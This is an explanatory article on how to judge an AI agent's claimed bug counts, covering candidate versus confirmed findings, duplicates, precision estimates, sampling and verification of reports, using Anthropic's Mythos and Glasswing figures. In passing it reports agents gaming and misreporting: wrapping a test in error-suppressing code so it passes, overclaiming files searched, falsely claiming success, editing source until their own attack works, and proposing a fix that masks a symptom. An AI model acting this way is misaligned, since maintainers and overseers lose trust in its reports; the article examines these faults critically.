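# How to judge an AI agent's claim to have found many bugs

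## What it means to say that an agent found a number of bugs

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its programmers did not intend. People have long looked for bugs by reading code and running tests, and now they also use AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a shell, a code editor or a browser. Companies that run these searches tend to announce a total. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to identify "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical. (A zero-day is a security flaw that the software's developers did not know about.) By late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total for the company and about 50 partners at more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity.

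A total like this depends on several facts, which are easier to tell apart once one has seen how a single finding comes about.

### How an agent searches code

A model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its steps and collects its output. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple one in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They start a sealed-off container that holds a program and its source code, then give the model a paragraph-long prompt that amounts to a request to find a security flaw. The model reads code, writes down what might be wrong, runs the program to check, and repeats this as needed. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or providing a report and a demonstration of the bug.

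Carlini and colleagues run many copies of the model at once and start each on a different file, because otherwise the copies would keep finding the same bug. Beforehand, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet might get a 5. At the end, the researchers give each report to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether the bug is real and interesting. This copy is a model judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output is correct.

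Some agents only read code. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, a guide from May 2026, considers this a workable way to find flaws, but an agent that cannot run the program cannot test whether an attacker could reach the faulty line. Other agents rely almost entirely on tests. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads code and its documentation, then proposes a property that should hold for every input. For example, if a function cuts a dictionary into slices, joining the slices should give back the original. The agent writes and runs a test that tries many inputs in search of a counterexample. If the test fails, the agent considers whether the mistake is in the code or in the test before it writes a report. In one run, the test passed at first because the agent had wrapped it in code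 that suppressed every error. When the agent removed that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

### The life of one finding

A hypothetical program displays photographs. A photograph file may include a caption, preceded by two bytes that give the caption's length. The program sets aside 256 bytes of memory, reads the length, and copies that many bytes of caption into the memory without checking that the length is 256 or less.

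An agent reads the file that handles captions and notices that the length comes straight from the photograph. This is a suspicion until the agent reports it, when it becomes a candidate, meaning a defect that an agent has reported and nobody else has checked. Published totals can be based on a slightly broader definition. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them, as a candidate.

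The candidate may be a false positive. For example, code in a file the agent never opened may reject any photograph with an overlong caption before the copying starts, in which case the defect does not exist.

To confirm that a reported bug is real, someone needs a reproducer, which is an input, script or test that makes the fault happen on another person's machine. In this example, the reproducer can be a photograph whose length field holds 5,000, followed by 5,000 bytes of caption. The program copies the whole caption into a space for 256 bytes and overwrites the next 4,744 bytes of memory. Confirming the bug also requires an oracle, which is a way to decide that this behaviour is a fault. For memory errors, the oracle can be a crash detector such as AddressSanitizer, which stops a program that touches memory it should not. If the program instead displayed the wrong date under a photograph,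 a crash detector would not catch the error, and the oracle would have to be a specification, a failing test or a person who knows the correct date.

The report now goes to the maintainer, a person responsible for the software project, who decides what to fix. It usually gives the bug's location in the code, an explanation, the reproducer and a proposed severity, and sometimes includes a draft fix. The maintainer has to decide whether the reported bug is real, new and serious. This work, called triage, is slow. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations, puts it at hours to days per report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Sometimes an outside security firm does a first round of triage before the maintainer sees the report. A candidate becomes a confirmed finding once a person or system other than the agent has judged it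 real, but the term means little unless the reader knows who or what made that judgment.

Even if the maintainer agrees that the check is missing, whether the bug is also a vulnerability depends on how people use the program. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone cross a security boundary that the software should enforce. If users open photographs that strangers send them, a stranger can overwrite memory on their machines, which crosses a boundary. If the program only opens files that it wrote itself, the missing check is an ordinary bug. Vulnerabilities also get a severity rating, usually low, medium, high or critical, based on how much harm they could do. A flaw that can only crash the viewer rates lower than one that lets the stranger run their own code.

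The fix is one line that compares the length with 256. The missing check was the root cause, meaning the mistake in the code that leads to one or more visible faults. After the fix, the project may publish an advisory, which is a notice describing the vulnerability, and the flaw may get a CVE record, which gives it a public identifier. Maintainers also ship fixes without either. A fix in the source code protects users only after the project releases it and they install the release, which is why SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* warns against treating a number of findings as an outcome.

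Flaws like the invented one occur in real software. Anthropic (2026) lists CVE-2026-63273 among its disclosed findings. In this bug, a length field in an encrypted PDF causes LibreOffice, an office suite, to write outside the memory it set aside.

### Five claims in one sentence

Now let an agent, or its owner, announce that "the agent found 100 bugs", with a severity for each. Whoever accepts the sentence at face value accepts five claims:

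1. Each of the 100 is real.
2. Each is distinct from the other 99.
3. Each was unknown before.
4. Each is as serious as stated.
5. The agent did the search it describes.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

One of the reports Maaz and colleagues sent was about python-dateutil, a library for handling dates. For certain input years, its function for computing Easter returned a date that was not a Sunday. The agent had run the code and observed this correctly, and the report was not a duplicate. But the maintainers answered that the behaviour was intended and followed from a difference between calendar systems, so the agent had not found a bug.

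Two reports can also describe the same bug. Suppose two agents examine the photograph program. One reports a crash when a user opens a file, and the other reports a crash when the program draws a thumbnail. Both crashes happen, but a maintainer can fix both by adding the one missing line. The second report is a duplicate, meaning that someone has already counted or reported its root cause. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

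Whether a bug was unknown depends on the date used. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, went through Anthropic's public ledger and counted 18 findings that had been patched before Anthropic reported them to the maintainer. Some of these may well have been unknown when the agent found them. Agents with the same tools also find the same bugs. Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, describes projects that receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row. An agent can also search the wrong copy of the code. Anthropic's guide mentions a team whose agent downloaded an outdated version of a library and reported a flaw that the version actually in use did not have. An engineer caught this by reading the transcript, the full record of the agent's tool calls and their results.

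A bug can be real but less severe than its rating. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, reviewers checked 1,752 findings rated high or critical. Of the 1,752 findings, 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real, but only 1,094 (about six in ten) were as severe as rated.

Unlike the other claims, the claim about the search concerns the whole run. Suppose the agent adds that it examined all 400 files of the program, but the transcript shows that it opened only 60. This is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The 100 bugs may still be valid, but the reader no longer has reason to think that the other 340 files are in better shape. A related failure is false success, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. The harness can cause a similar error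 even when the model misstates nothing. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) warns that an error message from the model's provider sometimes arrives as ordinary text, so the harness logs an empty run as finished. It also describes agents that edit the source code until their own attack works and then report the bug they have just made. The reported bug is then not in the original program, and the account of the search is also wrong.

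In an invented example, an agent files 100 bug reports, and reviewers find that 10 describe faults that do not exist. Of the other 90, 25 repeat a root cause that another report already covers. Maintainers had already fixed 5 of the remaining 65, and only 35 of the last 60 deserve the severity the agent gave them. A publisher could announce this run as 100, 90, 65, 60 or 35 bugs, and could defend each figure by saying what it counts.

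The main problem with claimed bugs has shifted from invention to duplication and low relevance to security. Through 2025, many maintainers had to deal with reports of invented bugs, and Stenberg's slides analyze one in which the function, the debugger session and the crash were all made up. By late 2026 he was receiving far more reports. Most were accurate about the code, but many were duplicates or described bugs with little or no bearing on security. In November, a single automated email brought curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic's own analysis had rated low severity (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

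### Why people quote the count, and how it differs from a test score

The count is attractive partly because it is easy to produce. A harness can add up the reports it stores, whereas checking them takes people. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security vendor, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, the review alone came to $128,000. A vendor has reasons to pick a striking case, but the arithmetic is ordinary.

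A count also fits in a headline, and the largest available number makes the best headline. The eWeek headline uses the 23,019 candidates, the figure that had been checked least. Comparing counts between two models, or between this month and last, requires caution because a total grows with the amount of code, the number of runs and the agent's readiness to report weak suspicions. A larger count may therefore reflect a better model or a larger budget. Cloudflare found that a single run of its early tool turned up only about half the bugs that several runs would, and it tunes its searching agents to over-report.

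Carlini and colleagues give a more respectable reason to count new bugs. Models are usually measured on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers, and those answers may have been in the model's training data. A bug that nobody knew about cannot have been there. This is a good argument, but it depends on each bug having been unknown, which someone has to establish separately.

A count of bugs found in ordinary code doesn't show what share of the bugs the agent found, because there is no complete list to check against. An agent that found 100 bugs could have searched a program with 110 or one with 10,000. Some tests do use a list of known bugs. PentesterLab (2026) describes one in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. If a model finds 24 of the 32, its recall, the share of the defects present that it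 found, is 75 per cent for the defects on the list. It may also report a real bug that isn't on the list, which a careless grader will mark as an error. Cloudflare declines to state a recall figure for its own system because it has no such list, and calls any such number speculative.

Precision, which some publishers call the true positive rate, is the share of checked candidates that prove to be real bugs. It is easier to estimate because it requires only a fair sample of the candidates and people with the time and knowledge to check them, not a complete list of bugs.

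## Which stage of checking the number counts, and what a checked sample shows

A total may count findings that only a model has seen, findings that a security firm has confirmed, or flaws that a maintainer has fixed. Anthropic's published figures for its own scans include about sixty candidate findings for every patched flaw, so the first thing to find out about a total is which stage it counts.

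Anthropic publishes these figures on a dashboard covering its scans of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). The latest version dates from 2 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still used those totals on 30 November.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic gives these counts for findings made since November 2025:

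| Stage | Count | What has happened by this point |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude has produced a crash or a hypothesis about a flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm has examined the candidate |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | The firm has judged it a real bug |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The maintainer has a report, 1,862 of them after review and 3,225 without it |
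| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has responded |
| Patched upstream | 629 | The project has released a fix since the report |
| Identifiers assigned | 733 | The finding has a CVE record or a GitHub advisory |

Six outside firms review candidate bugs. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is a real bug and, if so, rates its severity and writes the report for the maintainer. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed (94.2 per cent), a share Anthropic calls the true positive rate.

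"Valid" here includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they sit in code that ordinary use rarely reaches. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms' verdicts because it learns what a maintainer thinks only after the maintainer receives the report. It adds that a firm can wrongly call a finding valid or invalid, and it considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

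A smaller test shows how much the definition of precision matters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a check of 97 findings, all rated high or critical, from an early version of a scanner that Anthropic now offers to open-source projects. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, judged one finding invalid. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. Precision is 96 out of 97 (99 per cent) by the dashboard's definition, but 85 out of 97 (88 per cent) for a maintainer who wants new bugs.

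The later rows of the table do not follow neatly from the earlier ones, because findings reach maintainers by two routes. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings, almost two thirds of the reported total, to maintainers without a firm's review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The dashboard warns that this group may contain false positives, yet its opening line counts all 5,087 reported findings as disclosed "vulnerabilities". Of the 6,009 findings that firms confirmed, only 1,862 have reached a maintainer as reviewed reports. Many of the rest are waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

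An acknowledgement means that the maintainer responded, even if only to say the report is wrong. The 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, outnumber the patches because a single finding can have both and because a project can publish either before a fix ships. VulnCheck, which searches public records itself, attributes 442 CVE records to Anthropic, more than the 230 counted here.

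Critics as well as admirers produce misleading ratios by mixing stages. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. But maintainers cannot fix bugs that nobody has reported to them, so it is fairer to divide by the 5,087 findings that were reported. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in the ledger, a list that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard. The ledger keeps a finding's details sealed until its disclosure window closes, which may be why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. Dividing 629 by 5,087 gives 12 per cent, which is still low, though many of the reports are recent.

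Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) makes the opposite mistake by describing 5,276 entries in the ledger as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That number is the ledger's 7,349 entries minus 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Most of the 5,276 went to maintainers without any firm reviewing them.

### The partners' larger totals

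The biggest numbers come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they could search their own systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's open-source scans added 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these are rated high or critical.

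It is harder to say which stage of checking "verified" refers to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says that the figures come from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, and that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. One company might count every weakness its engineers accepted, while another counts only flaws that an attacker could use, and the total would treat them alike. The partners do own the software and know how people use it, whereas an outside firm has to work that out. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports over 9,300 patches so far, or about 7 per cent of the combined total.

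Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because most partners are missing from the data. That projection assumes the missing partners resemble those that answered. An organisation that found thousands of bugs and counted them carefully may be more willing to fill in a survey than one that found few, in which case a factor of five is too high. It could also be too low if the largest companies keep their numbers private.

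### How the figures changed between May and November

Anthropic's reported precision has risen. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, a news story from May, gives the first set of reviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August reviews, and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the number of candidates in the same update.

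| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reviewed but not valid | 174 | 432 | 367 |
| Share valid | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

The fourth row is the second row minus the third. Between August and November, reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 but valid ones rose by 1,433. Each new review can add at most one valid finding, so at least 65 candidates that counted as reviewed and not valid in August must have since changed category or left the count. There may be an innocent reason, such as a firm reversing a verdict after seeing a better reproducer, but Anthropic's published notes on changes between updates do not mention this one. The rise from 91.4 to 94.2 per cent is therefore poor evidence that the model became more accurate in the autumn.

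VulnCheck also doubts the rise, because the ledger's duplicates and withdrawals were growing at the same time. But duplicates cannot lower the rate, because the dashboard defines them as true positives. VulnCheck takes the new duplicates as a sign that other people had found the bugs first, whereas Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings.

Those repeats probably explain another mismatch. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in early October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, but a month later the dashboard listed only 3,225 direct reports. Adding the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, so the two figures match if nearly all the duplicates were sent as direct reports. In that case, about a third of the reports those maintainers received repeated something else Anthropic had found.

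### What a checked sample can show

The precision in the November reviews is 6,009 / 6,376 = 0.942. If the checked findings are a random sample from a larger pool, this is an estimate of the precision of the whole pool, and it will be off by some amount due to luck. A 95% confidence interval expresses how large that error is likely to be. The usual formula is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share that proved valid and n is the number checked. The square root is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the pool. The factor 1.96 is there because 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

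For the November reviews, the standard error is √(0.942 × 0.058 / 6,376), or about 0.003. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.006, so the interval runs from 93.7 to 94.8 per cent. Across many random samples of this size, about 95 per cent of the intervals computed this way would contain the true share.

The formula is unreliable for small samples with very high or very low shares. For the 96 valid findings out of 97, it gives an upper limit of 101 per cent. The Wilson interval, an alternative that avoids this problem, gives a range of 94.4 to 99.8 per cent, so the result is still compatible with one false report in eighteen.

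The November interval is very narrow, but it applies to all 37,966 candidates only if each had the same chance of review. The formula does not account for how candidates were chosen for review.

In an invented example, an agent reports 10,000 candidate bugs. Of these, 2,000 have a recorded crash, and 95 per cent of those are real. The other 8,000 are guesses from reading code, and 20 per cent of those are real. Reviewers start with the crashes, which are quick to check, and get through all 2,000 but none of the guesses. They estimate that 95 per cent of all the candidates are real, with an interval from 94 to 96 per cent. The true figure is 3,500 out of 10,000, or 35 per cent. A larger sample of crashes would have narrowed the interval but not corrected the error, because it would still have left out the guesses.

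Anthropic's reviewers also chose selectively, favouring the candidates that Claude considered severe. As of May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates (27 per cent) high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,752 of these had been assessed, and that reviewers had completed about 1,900 reviews in total. (The two sets may not match exactly, because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.) Reviewers had therefore checked about 28 per cent of the severe candidates and roughly 1 per cent of the others. This order is sensible because maintainers would rather hear about critical flaws first, but it means that the early precision figure describes the severe candidates and is very little evidence about the other 16,817.

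The neglected candidates are not necessarily worse. If the two sets do match, the May reviews included 148 lower-rated candidates, and 139 of them (94 per cent) were valid, slightly above the rate for the severe ones. But these 148 are a tiny part of the lower-rated group, and whoever picked them may have had a reason, such as a convincing reproducer.

### What the total could be

By November, reviewers had covered one candidate in six, which left 31,590 unreviewed. The total number of valid findings is the 6,009 that firms have confirmed plus an unknown share of the 31,590:

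| Precision among the 31,590 | Valid findings among them | Total valid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,159 | about 9,200 |
| 50% | 15,795 | about 21,800 |
| 94.2% | about 29,800 | about 35,800 |

All three totals are consistent with the published reviews, though the largest is almost four times the smallest. All three still count duplicates, which the November ledger suggests are common. A publisher who multiplies 37,966 by 94.2 per cent has chosen the bottom row without evidence about the candidates that make up most of the total.

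Critics sometimes choose the same row. In June, VulnCheck argued that Anthropic was swamped, because its backlog would stay about as large as it looked if the remaining 21,000 or so candidates converted at a similar rate to the first ones. That assumption is just as risky when a critic makes it, and VulnCheck acknowledged that many candidates might not survive triage.

Some evidence about unreviewed findings should eventually come from the maintainers who received them directly. So far the dashboard shows how many maintainers responded, but not what they concluded. Some projects have published their own verdicts. VulnCheck cites one of the less favorable sets, in which curl decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities. A rejected report can still describe a real bug, and one project is a poor guide to several hundred others.

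### How a random sample would settle it

A random sample would easily reduce the uncertainty. Anthropic could list the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, have a computer pick some at random, and send all of those to the firms, regardless of how they look. Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a given margin of error as n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin². It is safest to plan with p at one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. A margin of 5 percentage points needs 385 candidates, and a margin of 3 points needs 1,068. The firms' tally of reviews grew by more than that between late August and early November. At that pace, Anthropic could have had a sound estimate for the whole backlog in about ten weeks, though it would have had to put some urgent reviews aside.

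A simple random sample would contain few of the rarer kinds of candidate. The remedy is to stratify, which means dividing the candidates into groups, sampling at random within each group, and then weighting each result by the size of its group. Severity is an obvious basis for the groups. With the May figures, there would be a severe group of 6,202 and another group of 16,817. Suppose firms review 400 random candidates from each and find 92 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second to be valid. (These two percentages are invented.) The estimate for the total is

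6,202 × 0.92 + 16,817 × 0.60 ≈ 15,800

or 69 per cent of all candidates, with a margin of about 3.6 points. Pooling the 800 reviews without weights would give 76 per cent, which is too high, because the severe group makes up half of the sample and only about a quarter of the candidates.

The groups should also reflect which project each candidate belongs to, because mistakes within a project tend to repeat. If an agent wrongly treats a program as accepting files from strangers, every report that depends on this mistake fails, and fifty such reports contain much less information than fifty reports on fifty programs. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of sampled findings per project and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within one project are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten findings per project and a ρ of 0.2,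 the design effect is 2.8. A sample of 1,000 findings is then only as informative as about 360 independent ones, and the interval is about 1.7 times as wide. Sampling a few findings from each of many projects keeps m small, which reduces the design effect.

This correction applies to the published reviews too. Even if the firms had chosen their 6,376 candidates at random, the interval of 93.7 to 94.8 per cent would be too narrow if many candidates came from the same projects.

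A random sample can only measure how often the reviewing firms agree that a reported bug is valid. If the firms count known bugs as valid, the estimate will include them, and if a firm is too lenient, the estimate will be too high.

### The dispute over the 198 reviews

Most of these problems came up in April 2026, in an argument over Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* said in its headline that the claim depended on "just 198 manual reviews". The number was correct, but the article's complaint needs clarifying.

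Anthropic hired contractors to read 198 of Claude's reports and rate the severity of each flaw themselves. In around 90 per cent of cases, they chose exactly the same rating as Claude. Anthropic reasoned that if the rest of its findings were like these, thousands would be severe. The 90 per cent figure measures agreement about severity, whereas the 94.2 per cent on the November dashboard concerns whether a bug is real at all.

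Tom's Hardware made several objections besides the small number. Some of the bugs were in old software or were hard to exploit. Anthropic itself had concluded that a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used tool for processing video, was not critical. The model found potential ways to attack Linux but could not get any of them past the system's other defences, and some of the flaws it listed had recently been patched. The article also cited an analysis in which the software company Red Hat said that many of the bugs affected how a program works but not its security. Nobody outside Anthropic, which had a product to sell, could check the total, because the company kept most of the details secret until fixes were ready.

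The objection to the sample size is the weakest of these. With a random sample of 198 and a share of 90 per cent, the confidence interval runs from about 86 to 94 per cent. That is precise enough to support a claim about "thousands" if the pool contains several thousand findings with high ratings. Reviewing 2,000 findings would have narrowed the interval, but the claim needed an account of how Anthropic had picked the 198.

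Later reviews partly resolved the dispute. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the candidates rated severe and found that 1,094, or 62.4 per cent, were both real and severe. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 such candidates and projected nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. This extrapolation is more reliable than one covering all candidates, because reviewers had sampled this severity group most heavily, though not at random. The claim of "thousands" would also hold at a much lower rate, since the total would reach 2,000 if only about one in five of the remaining 4,450 candidates proved real and severe. It is hard to think of a selection method that would make the remaining candidates so much worse than the first 1,752, so "thousands" was probably right, at least by the reviewers' standard of severity.

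The same reviews suggest that Claude's ratings did not, in general, match the experts' 90 per cent of the time. Only 1,094 of the 1,587 real bugs, or 69 per cent, kept a rating of high or critical, far fewer than we would expect at that level of agreement. The November dashboard appears to support the original figure again, with exact agreement on 88.0 per cent of 1,868 findings. Claude had rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms kept 1,373 of them, or 96 per cent, in those two categories.

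Some of the difference between 69 and 96 per cent may come from better ratings by newer models. But the 1,868 are also a selected group, limited to reviewed findings in the disclosure ledger, which lists bugs that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic gives priority to severe bugs when it reports, so a bug that Claude rated critical and a firm rated low would enter the ledger later, and the comparison would miss the disagreement until then. The 198 reports in April could have had the same bias if Anthropic was preparing to send them out.

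Maintainers are further removed from Claude than the firms are, and they agree with it less. Garrity found that maintainers rated 51.3 per cent of findings in the September ledger high or critical, whereas Claude had rated 91.5 per cent that way. Tom's Hardware doubted that the flaws mattered much to attackers. By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of real attacks exploiting the flaws in 2 of the 442 CVE records it attributes to Anthropic. This only weakly supports the critics, because flaws are reported privately so that they can be fixed before anyone attacks them, and many of the records are only a few months old.

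### Code searched, money spent and findings thrown away

Even a total with every finding confirmed depends on how much code the agent searched. For Anthropic's scans, the best available measure of that is the number of projects, and the published numbers differ because they count different things. Anthropic's May post describes an effort to scan "thousands" of open-source projects, but it also reports that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 by then, which is the number to use for the May totals. Anthropic's dashboard gave 281 projects on the same day and 680 in November, but it counted only projects to which the company had disclosed at least one finding. Tom's Hardware mentions more than 7,000 pieces of software, but that figure comes from a separate test in which Mythos Preview produced crashes in around 600 cases and ten severe vulnerabilities.

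The 23,019 candidates in May came from a little over 1,000 projects, an average of about 20 per project. Dividing by 281 instead would give 82 and make the software look four times as buggy. Neither average accounts for project size, and the dashboard doesn't show the number of lines or files.

It also gives no costs, which matter when someone uses a total to compare two models or to decide whether a search is worth paying for. Suppose one agent finds 40 real bugs for $4,000 and another finds 60 in the same code for $60,000. The second found more, but each of its bugs cost ten times as much, and the first might have found just as many with a bigger budget. A fair comparison gives both agents the same budget and includes the cost of review, which in Contrast Security's example was about 400 times the scan fees.

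The last missing number is how many findings the agent or its owner discarded. VentureBeat describes earlier work in which Claude filtered its own output, removed duplicates and reordered the remaining findings before any human researcher saw them. The team had also concentrated on memory errors because these are the easiest to confirm. Both are sensible ways to save people's time, but they also raise the measured precision, which then applies only to the agent and its filter together, on one kind of bug. For example, an agent might have 1,000 suspicions, 300 of them right, and a filter might pass on 100, 90 of them right. The publisher can truthfully report 90 per cent precision even though the filter has discarded 210 real bugs.

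Discarding findings after review is more serious. If experts check 100 findings and reject 40, a publisher who announces only the other 60 can describe them all as confirmed, and readers cannot tell that the agent was wrong 40% of the time. Anthropic's ledger partly guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries on the list. But the 419 withdrawals are not a count of errors. According to Anthropic, an entry may count as withdrawn because the company retracted the finding, the bug was already known, or someone edited the details and the finding received a new entry.

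## How to check that a reported bug is real

To measure precision, someone has to check each report individually and decide whether the bug exists. The checker confirms that the cited code exists, runs the reproducer on a clean copy of the program, and makes sure the fault is in the program, not the test. Finally, the checker repairs the code and runs the reproducer again.

### Checking one report

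The easiest check is to look up the cited code in the stated version, which takes minutes and doesn't require running anything. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories, many of them for SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside other programs. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, examined six of these for the security company JFrog. One advisory placed the flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in the stated version. Two others depended on functions that did not exist until later versions. Another listed a fix in version 3.51.3 to a file that had not changed since 3.51.2.

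A bug reported with the wrong line number may still be real, because code moves between versions and the agent may have read a different one. If the described code exists elsewhere, the checker should find out which version the agent used and continue checking the report against that version.

The next step is to run the reproducer on a copy of the program that the agent has never touched. Berger compiled SQLite's official releases in isolated containers with AddressSanitizer turned on, then entered the database commands from each advisory. The commands from three of the six advisories ran normally. SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before it reached the supposedly faulty code, and a hasty checker could mistake those error messages for the reported fault.

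It helps to write down, before running a test, what output would show the bug. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests bug reports automatically and takes this precaution. One agent writes a reproducer. A second agent, which cannot see the first one's reasoning, decides what signal to expect, copies the files into a fresh workspace and runs them again. In one example, the report described a 64-bit number that lost half its bits. The second agent expected an error from a detector for undefined behaviour, and it rejected the reproducer after trying several settings without getting that error.

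If something does go wrong, the checker has to find out where. A crash detector prints a stack trace, the chain of function calls that led to the fault. If the chain ends inside the reproducer's own code, the test itself crashed, and the program may be fine. The checker can also try a harmless input as a control. For the invented photograph program from earlier, that would be a picture with a 100-byte caption. If the program crashes on that too, the overlong caption is probably not the cause.

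Applying the agent's proposed fix tests its explanation of the bug. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) prints in full its agent's report on a function that cuts a dictionary into slices. Given five entries and a slice size of two, the function returned the first two entries three times, because each pass through its loop started again from the beginning. The proposed fix makes the loop continue from where it stopped, and the slices then add up to the original dictionary. If the fault had remained, the bug could still have been real, but the agent's explanation would have been doubtful.

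A fix can also remove a bug's symptom without correcting its cause. The same agent found that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that only allows positive ones, because the arithmetic lost accuracy for large values. The agent suggested replacing any negative result with zero. Its test would then have passed, since it only checked for negative results, but the arithmetic would have been as inaccurate as before. The bug was real, and NumPy's maintainers merged a patch.

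Rerunning the test on the fixed code can show that the test was wrong even though the bug was real. Another of the agent's reports concerned a function that computes a hash, a short fingerprint of some data. A coding mistake gave every list the same hash. The agent's fix gives different hashes to lists with different contents, but the function deliberately sorts each list first, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] still share a hash. The agent's test can therefore fail on the fixed code, because it requires different hashes for any two different lists, including those that differ only in order.

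Failing to reproduce a bug does not prove that the report is false, because some bugs appear only with particular hardware, settings or timing. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "not reproduced", in addition to "real" and "false", and a publisher should not quietly count unreproduced reports as either.

### What each oracle can establish

Memory-error detectors provide the clearest check on whether a reported memory bug is real. AddressSanitizer marks the areas around each block of memory in use, and blocks the program has released, as out of bounds, and raises an alarm if the program accesses them. An alarm from an unmodified program is very strong evidence of a real bug, but it does not show that an attacker could trigger the error. The detector also cannot find bugs in code that doesn't run.

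How much a failing test proves depends on where its expected result came from. If the maintainers wrote the test and it used to pass, a failure is strong evidence that something broke, but a failure in a test the agent just wrote shows only that the code doesn't do what the agent expected.

A second implementation can sometimes supply the expected result. The checker gives the same input to two programs, or to an old and a new version of one program. If the question has one right answer and the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. If the outputs match, both programs may still share a mistake.

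Comparing two inputs in the same program can also work. Zhao and colleagues describe a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine that made negating the text "2147483648" about 31 times slower than negating "42". Both answers were correct, so neither a crash detector nor a test of the output would have caught the bug.

With property-based testing, the strength of the evidence depends on where the property comes from. NumPy's distribution excludes negative numbers by mathematical definition, so that property is hard to dispute. For requests, a library that fetches web pages, Maaz and colleagues' agent inferred a property from a name. It tested whether a class called LookupDict behaved like a dictionary and found that it did not, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it was never meant to.

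The most persuasive check is a working demonstration of harm. The checker installs the program as its users would and shows, for example, that one customer can open another customer's invoices. This takes more work than the other methods. A demonstration that needs an unusual setup is less persuasive, and the need for that setup also affects the bug's severity rating.

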